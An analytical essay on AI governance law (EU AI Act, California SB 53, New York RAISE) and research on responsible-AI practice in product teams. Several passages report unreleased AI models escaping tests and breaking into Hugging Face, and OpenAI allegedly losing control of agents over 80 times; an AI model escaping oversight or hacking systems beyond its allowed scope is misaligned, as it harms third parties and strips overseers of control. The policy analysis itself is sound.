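The EU AI Act classes software that filters job applications as high-risk. Article 17 requires the provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, to have a quality management system with written policies and procedures in 13 areas. These include data management, monitoring after sale, reporting serious incidents, the responsibilities of managers and staff, and testing before, during and after development.

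Much of this resembles what Microsoft's 2022 Standard requires. But a provider can't remove items from Article 17 the way Microsoft can rewrite its own Standard at any time. The provider must also keep the documentation for ten years after the product goes on the market and hand it over if a regulator asks.

For most high-risk uses, including hiring, the provider checks its own system before launch and signs a declaration that it complies, so an employer could use a hiring tool that no outsider had checked. The main deterrent is that a regulator might examine the files later and impose a fine. Independent assessors check some biometric systems and AI in certain products that already needed outside approval.

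An ISO certificate isn't enough to show that a provider complies with Article 17. The ISO standard is largely about whether an organization manages its AI in line with its own objectives, while Article 17 is about whether its products meet the Act. European standards bodies have been drafting a separate standard for Article 17.

These duties don't apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as elevators. The hiring tool's provider gets an extra 16 months, during which its internal rules may be the main check on the product.

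### Frameworks that Brussels can read

The EU has separate rules for general-purpose models. A company whose model is capable enough to pose "systemic risk" must assess and reduce that risk, and it usually shows that it has done so by signing the EU's Code of Practice. Signatories write a safety and security framework, give the European Commission access to it, and report on each such model before release. The public may get only a summary. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but a company that doesn't sign must show another way that it complies with the AI Act.

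The Code names four risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The list seems to have influenced company documents. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, but the framework it published for legal purposes a year later includes harmful manipulation. Microsoft updated its framework in early 2026, partly to match new legal requirements, and clarified how it tracks manipulation and loss of control. But it said the changes "do not reflect shifts in operational policy", so the law may have changed what Microsoft discloses more than what its teams do.

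Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and restrict their sale. It can also fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report from December 4, the Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as this month, after the break-ins by their models.

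The companies may have a defense. *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, an October 2026 article in The Next Web, says some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market or into service. The models that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased, so on a plain reading the exemption covers them.

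There are several replies to this:

- The exemption excludes testing "in real world conditions". A model that breaks into a real company is certainly in the real world, although legislators were probably thinking of planned trials and not of escapes.
- The Act tells providers to reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development". That word would do very little if everything before release were exempt.
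- Staff may already be using an unreleased model for their everyday work, which looks more like putting it into service than like research.

The second reply seems the strongest because it relies on the text of the duty, but no court has decided the question. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could inspect a model the day after its launch but could do little about the tests in which the worst incidents of 2026 happened.

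### SB 53: write your own rules, then follow them

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers that train models using extremely large amounts of computing power. Its strictest duties apply to "large" developers, which the California Department of Technology defines as those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting affiliates.

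California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* contains the main duties under SB 53. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for catastrophic risk. Fortune (2026) summarizes such risk as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. The framework must explain, among other things, how the developer sets capability thresholds, decides on safeguards, responds to incidents and manages the risks of using its models internally. SB 53 therefore clearly covers internal use, while it is disputed whether EU rules do.

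If the developer materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. It may remove trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but it must describe what it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

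Nobody outside the company has to approve any of this. The developer must describe its approach to using outside assessors and disclose how far they were involved with each model, but it could apparently answer that they weren't. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government bodies ways to verify what the companies say. It also argues that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluating models, which suggests that the state so far relies more on trusting companies than on checking their claims.

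The fine depends on how serious the violation is, up to $1 million, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer with revenue of $500 million and 0.01% for one with $10 billion. The EU's maximum for the larger developer would be $300 million.

### Whistleblowers and incidents that nobody has to report

Outsiders will often need an employee to tell them that a company has broken its own framework. The law firm ZwillGen explains that under SB 53, developers can't stop covered employees from making a report if the employees have reasonable cause to believe there is a danger to public health or safety or a violation of the Act. From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish an annual summary of the reports the office has reviewed, without naming anyone.

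The weak point of the Act's whistleblower protections is that they cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a product team who noticed that colleagues had skipped a review might not qualify and would have to rely on California's general whistleblower laws. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes the narrow eligibility to late amendments.

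Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state said the Hugging Face attack fell below the law's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The Act counts a loss of control as a critical incident if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt in the attack.

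That threshold is too high for a law meant to give the state early evidence of danger. Airlines report near misses because the same fault could cause a crash next time, and a model that escapes from a test and breaks into another company is a good example of a near miss.

### Two complaints about OpenAI's frameworks

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has twice accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. In February 2026, it said OpenAI had released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for a model with that level of cyber risk. OpenAI told Nolan (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance".

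The second accusation is easier to check. OpenAI says in its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 that it will assign each new model a risk tier from one to three for cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's published assessments for three later releases, including Astra, contain no such tiers. OpenAI again said it was complying.

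OpenAI did assess those models under its Preparedness Framework. But the Midas Project points out that this framework has no category for loss of control, the danger the Hugging Face attack had just demonstrated. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers without publishing them, or never assigned them at all, but either way the public has no summary of an assessment OpenAI said it would make.

Before ruling on whether OpenAI followed its own rules, a court would also have to decide which of the company's two documents is binding. If the Preparedness Framework counts under SB 53, then whether OpenAI really halted Astra's development in August becomes a legal question. If only the Frontier Governance Framework counts, OpenAI can rewrite the Preparedness Framework, which is older and better known, without giving the state a reason. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, says companies are free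 to choose their rules but "you have to follow through".

There is no public record of a fine under SB 53 so far.

### New York, Illinois and Washington

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish a safety framework, but it gives them 72 hours to report incidents, compared with 15 days under SB 53. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers and read what they submit.

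The bill New York's legislature passed in 2025 went further and would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law, SB 53. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that SB 53 had already lost some of its stricter provisions after lobbying by the technology industry. Illinois has since adopted a similar framework.

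Congress could override, or pre-empt, all of these laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress that November to oppose another attempt, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. In December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president's order can't repeal a state law.

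*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, an October 2026 article in The Next Web, reports that a draft bill Anthropic had circulated in Congress would override some state laws. Anthropic said it would rewrite that part. Congress doesn't appear to have passed any such law by early December 2026, so SB 53 is still in force.

### When a safety promise is false

US states could punish false promises long before they had AI laws, because a company that misleads the public about its product can break consumer-protection law, whatever the subject. Meta's privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission, for example, came from a case about broken privacy promises.

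California used this route when it sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments, but "failed to comply with its own internal policies". It also alleges that OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack only when Hugging Face told it days later, and that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

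These are allegations, and OpenAI disputes the state's approach. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said the suit seemed to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The company also said it had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack.

The first page of the complaint cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. These laws may still overlap with SB 53, because *California AG’s Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI* explains that breaking any other law can also violate the Unfair Competition Law.

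The penalty is $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants, so the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. If each of 80 incidents were one violation by each defendant, the two would owe $400,000 in total. If the court instead counted one violation for each of a million customers who had relied on a misleading statement, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and is seeking a court order to change how the company works, which could matter more than the money.

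Florida sued OpenAI in June under the state's deceptive-practices law and other laws, and is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). The case is about ChatGPT's safety for the public.

Consumer-protection cases can uncover much more about a company than SB 53 does, because a court can force the company to hand over internal rules it never meant to publish. But this usually happens after something has gone wrong. California subpoenaed OpenAI in September, and the state complains that the company's answers to its subpoenas so far have been largely public material and redacted messages.

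### Does liability make companies publish less?

A company lawyer might conclude from the California case that vague safety promises are legally safer than specific ones. If a developer promises to monitor every test of its most capable models and misses one, it has made a false statement that a court can check. A developer that says only that it takes safety seriously runs less risk if it misses a test, because courts tend to treat vague praise of one's own product as harmless.

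Some companies have moved in this direction. Google deleted its list of forbidden applications, Microsoft hasn't published its new Standard, and Anthropic's safety roadmap is nonbinding. But each had other reasons, and none has publicly cited the risk of lawsuits.

The timing doesn't fit the argument well either. Consumer-protection law already applied in 2022, when Microsoft published its Standard. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, which makes a very specific promise about risk tiers, three months after the Midas Project's first accusation. Companies also keep answering voluntary questionnaires such as the Hiroshima reporting framework, which the G7 started and the OECD runs. Nobody checks the answers against internal records, and some are very short. Microsoft, for example, answered "yes" when asked whether it used incident reports to help identify risks.

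Other answers in the same report are testable promises. Microsoft wrote that it would pause development and deployment if, while applying its frontier framework, it found a risk it couldn't sufficiently reduce. If it carried on anyway, a prosecutor could use that statement against it. Microsoft made the promise despite this legal risk, and has since helped develop a second version of the questionnaire, which adds topics such as agents.

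Keeping its rules secret also gives a company only limited protection. California's case is largely about general reassurances, so a company that hid its rules could still be sued if it told customers that its products were safe. Avoiding that risk would mean dropping the claim, which would hurt sales. Investigators can also demand internal documents, so a secret rule can still end up in a complaint.

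Companies are more likely to keep publishing their rules but soften the wording, replacing "will" with "aim to", and readers may not notice. They might also write down fewer rules.

Supporters of SB 53 can reply that a developer that has to publish a framework can't avoid liability by keeping quiet. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* presented the bill as a transparency requirement for the largest companies. The Act also protects a developer's good-faith statements if they were reasonable at the time, so an honest mistake shouldn't lead to a penalty under its ban on misleading statements.

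This reply is convincing about whether companies will publish, but much less so about what they will publish. SB 53 specifies which subjects developers must cover but lets them decide how strict to be. A cautious lawyer could still recommend a framework with high thresholds and few deadlines, which the company could easily comply with. The Act also covers only catastrophic risks, so Microsoft can still choose whether to publish its rules on unfair hiring tools, and Meta its rules on what chatbots may say to teenagers.

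Mandatory publication may also be challenged in court. Elon Musk's company xAI has sued to block a different California law, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI argues that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak, and that it would have to reveal trade secrets. Sokhansanj notes that others could use the same arguments against future transparency laws, but that OpenAI and Anthropic have simply published the summaries. A court refused xAI's request to suspend the law, and California is defending that decision on appeal, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026).

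California argues that the training-data law requires only facts that help consumers choose a product. That argument would be harder to make for SB 53, because the framework it requires contains a company's opinions about which risks are catastrophic and how much protection is enough.

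## What studies of product teams have found

An auditor can check that a team filled in its forms, but that doesn't show whether the forms changed what the team built. Researchers have mostly studied that question by asking the people who do the work. Their answers suggest that companies take responsible AI more seriously than they did in 2019, but that teams still often do this work just before a launch, and only if there is time. Very few studies have measured whether the rules reduce harm.

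### 161 studies, two experiments

The August 2026 review by Deng and colleagues is the broadest summary of this evidence. They started with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases by keyword, and followed citations until they found nothing new. They included peer-reviewed studies of people working on AI in industry and left out papers that only tested a tool or an algorithm.

Researchers conducted interviews for 106 of the 161 papers, surveys for 28 and workshops for 26, and some combined these methods. Only three papers used contextual inquiry, which involves observing and questioning people as they work, and only two used controlled experiments. The literature therefore provides much better evidence of what practitioners think than of what they do. An engineer might tell an interviewer that the team tests for fairness, without knowing that a colleague skipped the last test.

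The search ended in August 2025, before Microsoft announced its rewritten Standard. Most of the studies concern older kinds of machine learning, and Deng and colleagues recommend that future researchers study companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. The findings are therefore a better guide to rules about hiring tools than to frontier safety frameworks.

Most participants were in the United States or Europe. The exact share is uncertain because the review gives the proportion of papers that included people from the United States as about 80% in one place and 38% in another. Only nine papers included anyone from Asia.

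Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had written papers that met the review's inclusion criteria. They know the field well and do not flatter large companies, but some of them are assessing the industry that employs them, partly on the basis of their own earlier work.

### From volunteers to job titles

For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organizations, mostly in late 2019. All of them did some work on responsible AI, but 11 did it as volunteers on top of their official jobs, and 14 worked on their projects alone. Some companies set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models about to go into use.

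No one was clearly in charge of responsible-AI issues, and one interviewee described colleagues responding to a new one with "Whose job is this?" Several interviewees said that their companies acted mainly when they feared bad publicity, so staff learned to ask in meetings what would happen if the investigative news outlet ProPublica found out. Employees who volunteered for responsible-AI work struggled to get credit for it in their performance reviews.

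Deng and colleagues found that product teams' responsible-AI practices changed from about 2023. In earlier studies, teams often kept no record of how they had chosen their data or tested a model for harm. Later studies describe specialist jobs, such as responsible-AI engineer and policy analyst, and regular procedures for testing fairness. By 2024, some companies had made good documentation a performance target for staff.

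Most of this evidence for a shift comes from comparing studies of different people. A researcher who recruits responsible-AI specialists in 2024 will find that specialist jobs exist, but may not learn how many product teams ever meet a specialist. The review includes stronger evidence from Vaast, who interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. The practitioners thought that people had come to treat AI ethics as more important. This is still an opinion about attitudes, but the change can't be due to a different choice of interviewees.

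The old problems persisted after companies created specialist responsible-AI roles. More than 120 of the 161 papers, spanning the whole period, mention that companies give responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development. Recent studies still describe specialist teams as badly understaffed. The problem is worse at startups, which may be fighting to survive and have no specialists.

Ownership can also become unclear again after a company has settled it. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) reports that frequent reorganizations broke up the working relationships ethics staff depended on. One intern had three bosses in three months and couldn't find out which projects colleagues had already tried. A written standard should help, because a requirement and its named approver can outlast a particular manager, but someone still has to know which new team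 has taken over the work.

### The launch date usually wins

*Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (Madaio, Stark and colleagues, 2020) describes work with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies to find out what would help teams. The researchers held 14 interviews and then 27 workshops, in which participants criticized and rewrote a draft fairness checklist. Three of the four researchers worked at Microsoft Research and the fourth was an intern there. Many requirements in Microsoft's 2022 Standard came from a checklist that appears to be this one.

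Participants said that teams often discovered fairness problems by chance, for example when an engineer noticed something odd and mentioned it to whoever sat nearby. Participants wanted to do better but had little time. One, whose competitors released something every week, said, "I get paid to go fast." Another explained that overloaded teams first drop whatever isn't part of the official process.

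That is a good argument for binding rules, since a requirement is harder to drop than a good intention. But a requirement also competes with the launch date, and product managers usually control the budget and the schedule. Ali and colleagues interviewed ethics staff, who said that most product teams were friendly and agreed with them in principle, but that trouble began when a recommendation would delay a launch.

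Timing made this worse, because teams often asked for an ethics review only after they had trained the model, when a serious objection could mean starting again. Staff had much better experiences when they joined at the idea stage, because the team could still change direction easily. This supports Microsoft's rule that reviewers must approve an Impact Assessment before development starts.

Companies also reward what they can measure. One interviewee had interned at a company that made money by keeping users engaged. His team wanted to slow down some features to make them safer, but first had to prove that leaving them alone would cost more money than slowing them down. He never saw anyone prove this. Under such a rule, a risky feature goes ahead by default, because good evidence of harm often arrives only after launch.

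Deng and colleagues cite studies from 2024 and 2025 in which practitioners still had time for only a superficial check for bias. Some worked to schedules set by the product teams whose models they were checking.

### The price of objecting

One participant in the checklist study said that with no official moment for raising a concern, the only option was to be the "annoying squeaky wheel". Another had heard senior staff tell a room of junior designers to do the ethical thing and not worry about their careers, and pointed out that this advice is much easier for senior people to follow.

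Ali and colleagues examined this risk most closely. They interviewed 25 people, 21 of whom worked on AI ethics or a related area, and spent about 40 hours observing talks, webinars and conferences. One man, whom they call Dave, had started the AI ethics work at his company. He left because he expected to be the one to find a serious problem just before or after a launch, with no protection if he reported it. Several interviewees thought the risk was greater for people from marginalized groups. Many mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google made headlines.

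These accounts don't establish how common the problem is. The researchers told people they were interested in barriers and challenges, which may have attracted those with complaints. But many of the more than 150 people they contacted declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice, and those with the worst experiences may have been the least free to talk. One of the four researchers worked at Google, which could also have made some people cautious.

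A formal review can make it easier to object, because raising problems is the reviewer's job and not a sign of being difficult. A few interviewees worked at companies with compulsory impact assessments, where a committee had to approve any "sensitive use". They generally liked the system and thought it caught problems that a team would otherwise have missed. Microsoft uses the same term, but the researchers disguised the companies' names, so saying that these people worked there would be a guess.

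Participants in the checklist study had seen something similar with accessibility (making products usable for people with disabilities). One recalled that teams used to launch products despite accessibility problems but now "definitely block shipping" over them. Once the company had a clear list of checks, it no longer mattered whether one person or twenty had raised an issue. This is one person's memory of one company, but it suggests that a rule can become strong enough to stop a launch if managers back it for several years.

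Rakova and colleagues also asked groups at a machine learning conference how a company could improve. Several groups recommended giving a veto to people at many levels, from individual employees to oversight committees and outside investors, and said that nobody should be able to overrule a decision to stop. That goes further than SAP's 2022 policy, which gave the Executive Board the final decision. An absolute veto for every employee would probably be unworkable, since one person could halt a useful product over a misunderstanding. A temporary veto might work better, with any reviewer able to pause a launch until a named executive overruled the objection in writing.

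### Forms that change nothing

Ali and colleagues borrow a distinction from research on organizations between companies where staff ignore the official policy and companies where staff follow it faithfully but the result is much the same as before. A complete assessment that influenced nobody looks the same on paper as a useful one.

Teams can produce empty paperwork without meaning to deceive anyone. Deng and colleagues describe practitioners who tried to address bias by deleting people's sex from the data. This would have achieved little on the hiring tool that marked applicants down for career breaks, because the model could still have used the breaks. Other practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding what the measures meant. Either team could truthfully record that it had taken steps on fairness. Training should help with this, and so should Microsoft's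 champions, if they have time to check the work as well as the form.

Numerical targets are particularly awkward. When ethics staff suggested a fairness toolkit, engineers would ask what score they had to reach ("Is it 80%? 85%?"), and often there was no good answer. Some participants in the checklist study worried instead that any fixed number would be easy to game, so the researchers left thresholds out of their checklist and used words such as "scrutinize" to start a discussion. Microsoft's 2022 Standard takes a middle course by having teams choose their own targets.

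Madaio and colleagues also looked at older uses of checklists. Airline pilots sometimes skipped items or ran several together because they thought other checks covered them, and missed critical actions as a result. Surgeons at first refused to use checklists. Where hospitals adopted them, nurses felt more able to raise safety concerns, and surgeons were more likely to listen. The benefit came partly from the conversation, which a team loses if one person fills in the form alone.

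*Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) offers some insight into which rules engineers take seriously. The study tested a way to turn the EU AI Act into engineering tasks at a startup that makes AI software for training and supporting industrial workers. The company already had an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but its developers knew little about what the law would require of a particular product.

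Jarvers, who was also the company's AI governance officer, reduced the relevant articles to 14 requirements. In November 2025, seven developers and a product owner spent 90 minutes on them. In small groups, they wrote down what they already did about each requirement and suggested what else they could do. Everyone then placed the suggestions on a grid by likely impact and effort. The company turned the results into a 12-month plan and put the tasks in the same software it used for its other engineering work.

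| Requirement | How the developers saw it | First step |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic logs | Useful, because they would help trace errors that customers reported | Install a monitoring tool |
| Telling people they are dealing with AI | Already part of the product | Check the existing labels and messages |
| Technical documentation | "Negligible" benefit beyond compliance | Draw diagrams of the system's architecture |
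| Formal risk management | Much effort for little impact, since they already looked for risks while testing and debugging | Update the existing risk system |

The developers cared about requirements that helped them or their users, and saw those that mainly helped auditors as box-ticking. This is understandable but awkward, because documentation and formal risk assessment make up a large part of any internal standard. Outsiders also need that paperwork, since they can't rely on a developer's memory of considering the risks. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos suggest explaining to teams how a requirement could improve the product. That may work for logs, but some documents are needed mainly so that other people can check the work, and teams should be told so.

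The workshop changed some minds. One participant came to see governance as less of a "necessary evil". But seven of the eight participants still agreed afterward that it competed with product quality for time and resources. The colleague who questioned them had designed the workshop and had a professional interest in its success, although an outside researcher helped to run the workshop. The published follow-up lasted eight weeks. The company's products also weren't high-risk under the Act, so the company had little to lose by being slow.

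Deng and colleagues worry that AI laws could encourage more empty paperwork. They point to research on American employers, who responded to vague anti-discrimination laws by creating personnel procedures. Courts came to accept these procedures as evidence that an employer had been careful, even when its treatment of workers hadn't changed. A court could make the same mistake with a thick file of impact assessments. Deng and colleagues prefer laws that make companies justify their tradeoffs and show what they did about each risk they found.

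### A study that could measure harm

None of the four field studies set out to measure whether a company's rules made its products less harmful. Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024) found a similar gap in the wider research. Their paper, *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, reports that researchers had mostly tested whether such tools were easy to use, not whether they changed how people developed AI or the resulting systems. They recommend learning from medicine and education, where researchers have long tested whether interventions work. *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* by Madaio, Chen and colleagues, the follow-up to the checklist study, examines how practitioners adapt a general checklist to their own product, but not whether the product becomes fairer.

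A large company could run a proper test when it next adds a requirement. To find out whether a second, independent reviewer makes products safer, for example, it could randomly pick half of its product teams to start with the new rule and bring in the rest a year later. Outside testers who didn't know which teams had the extra reviewer would then examine products from both groups.

Complaints and incident reports could be misleading measures of whether a standard works, because a good standard may encourage people to report more problems. The testers would do better to look for specific failures, such as a large gap between groups, using their own data that the product teams hadn't seen. They would also need to follow projects that teams changed or abandoned during review, because the standard's main benefit may be stopping the worst ideas.

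Rare harms would be hard to study even at a very large company. If 2% of launches led to a serious incident and a new rule cut this to 1%, the company would need roughly 2,300 launches in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is nearly two years' worth of generative AI releases at Microsoft's recent rate. A more common failure would be easier to study. If the rule reduced the share of products that failed an independent fairness test from 30% to 20%, about 300 products in each group would be enough. Both figures are minimums, because products from the same team tend to have similar faults.

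Meta may have accidentally made a rough comparison possible when it exempted the European Union from its plan for automated reviews. Researchers could compare how often the same new feature caused problems inside and outside the EU. The result would still be useful, though stricter European law would make it hard to isolate the effect of the reviews.

A smaller study could at least show whether reviews change designs. A researcher could take 100 assessments at random, compare each product's plan before and after the review, and ask the team which changes it would have made anyway. This would show how often a review changed nothing, which no company publishes, but it wouldn't prove that the changes prevented harm.

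The main obstacle to studying product teams is access, because companies control the records and often bind their staff to secrecy. Companies would also be tempted to publish only good results. An agreement to release the findings, signed before anyone had seen them, would make such a study much easier to trust.
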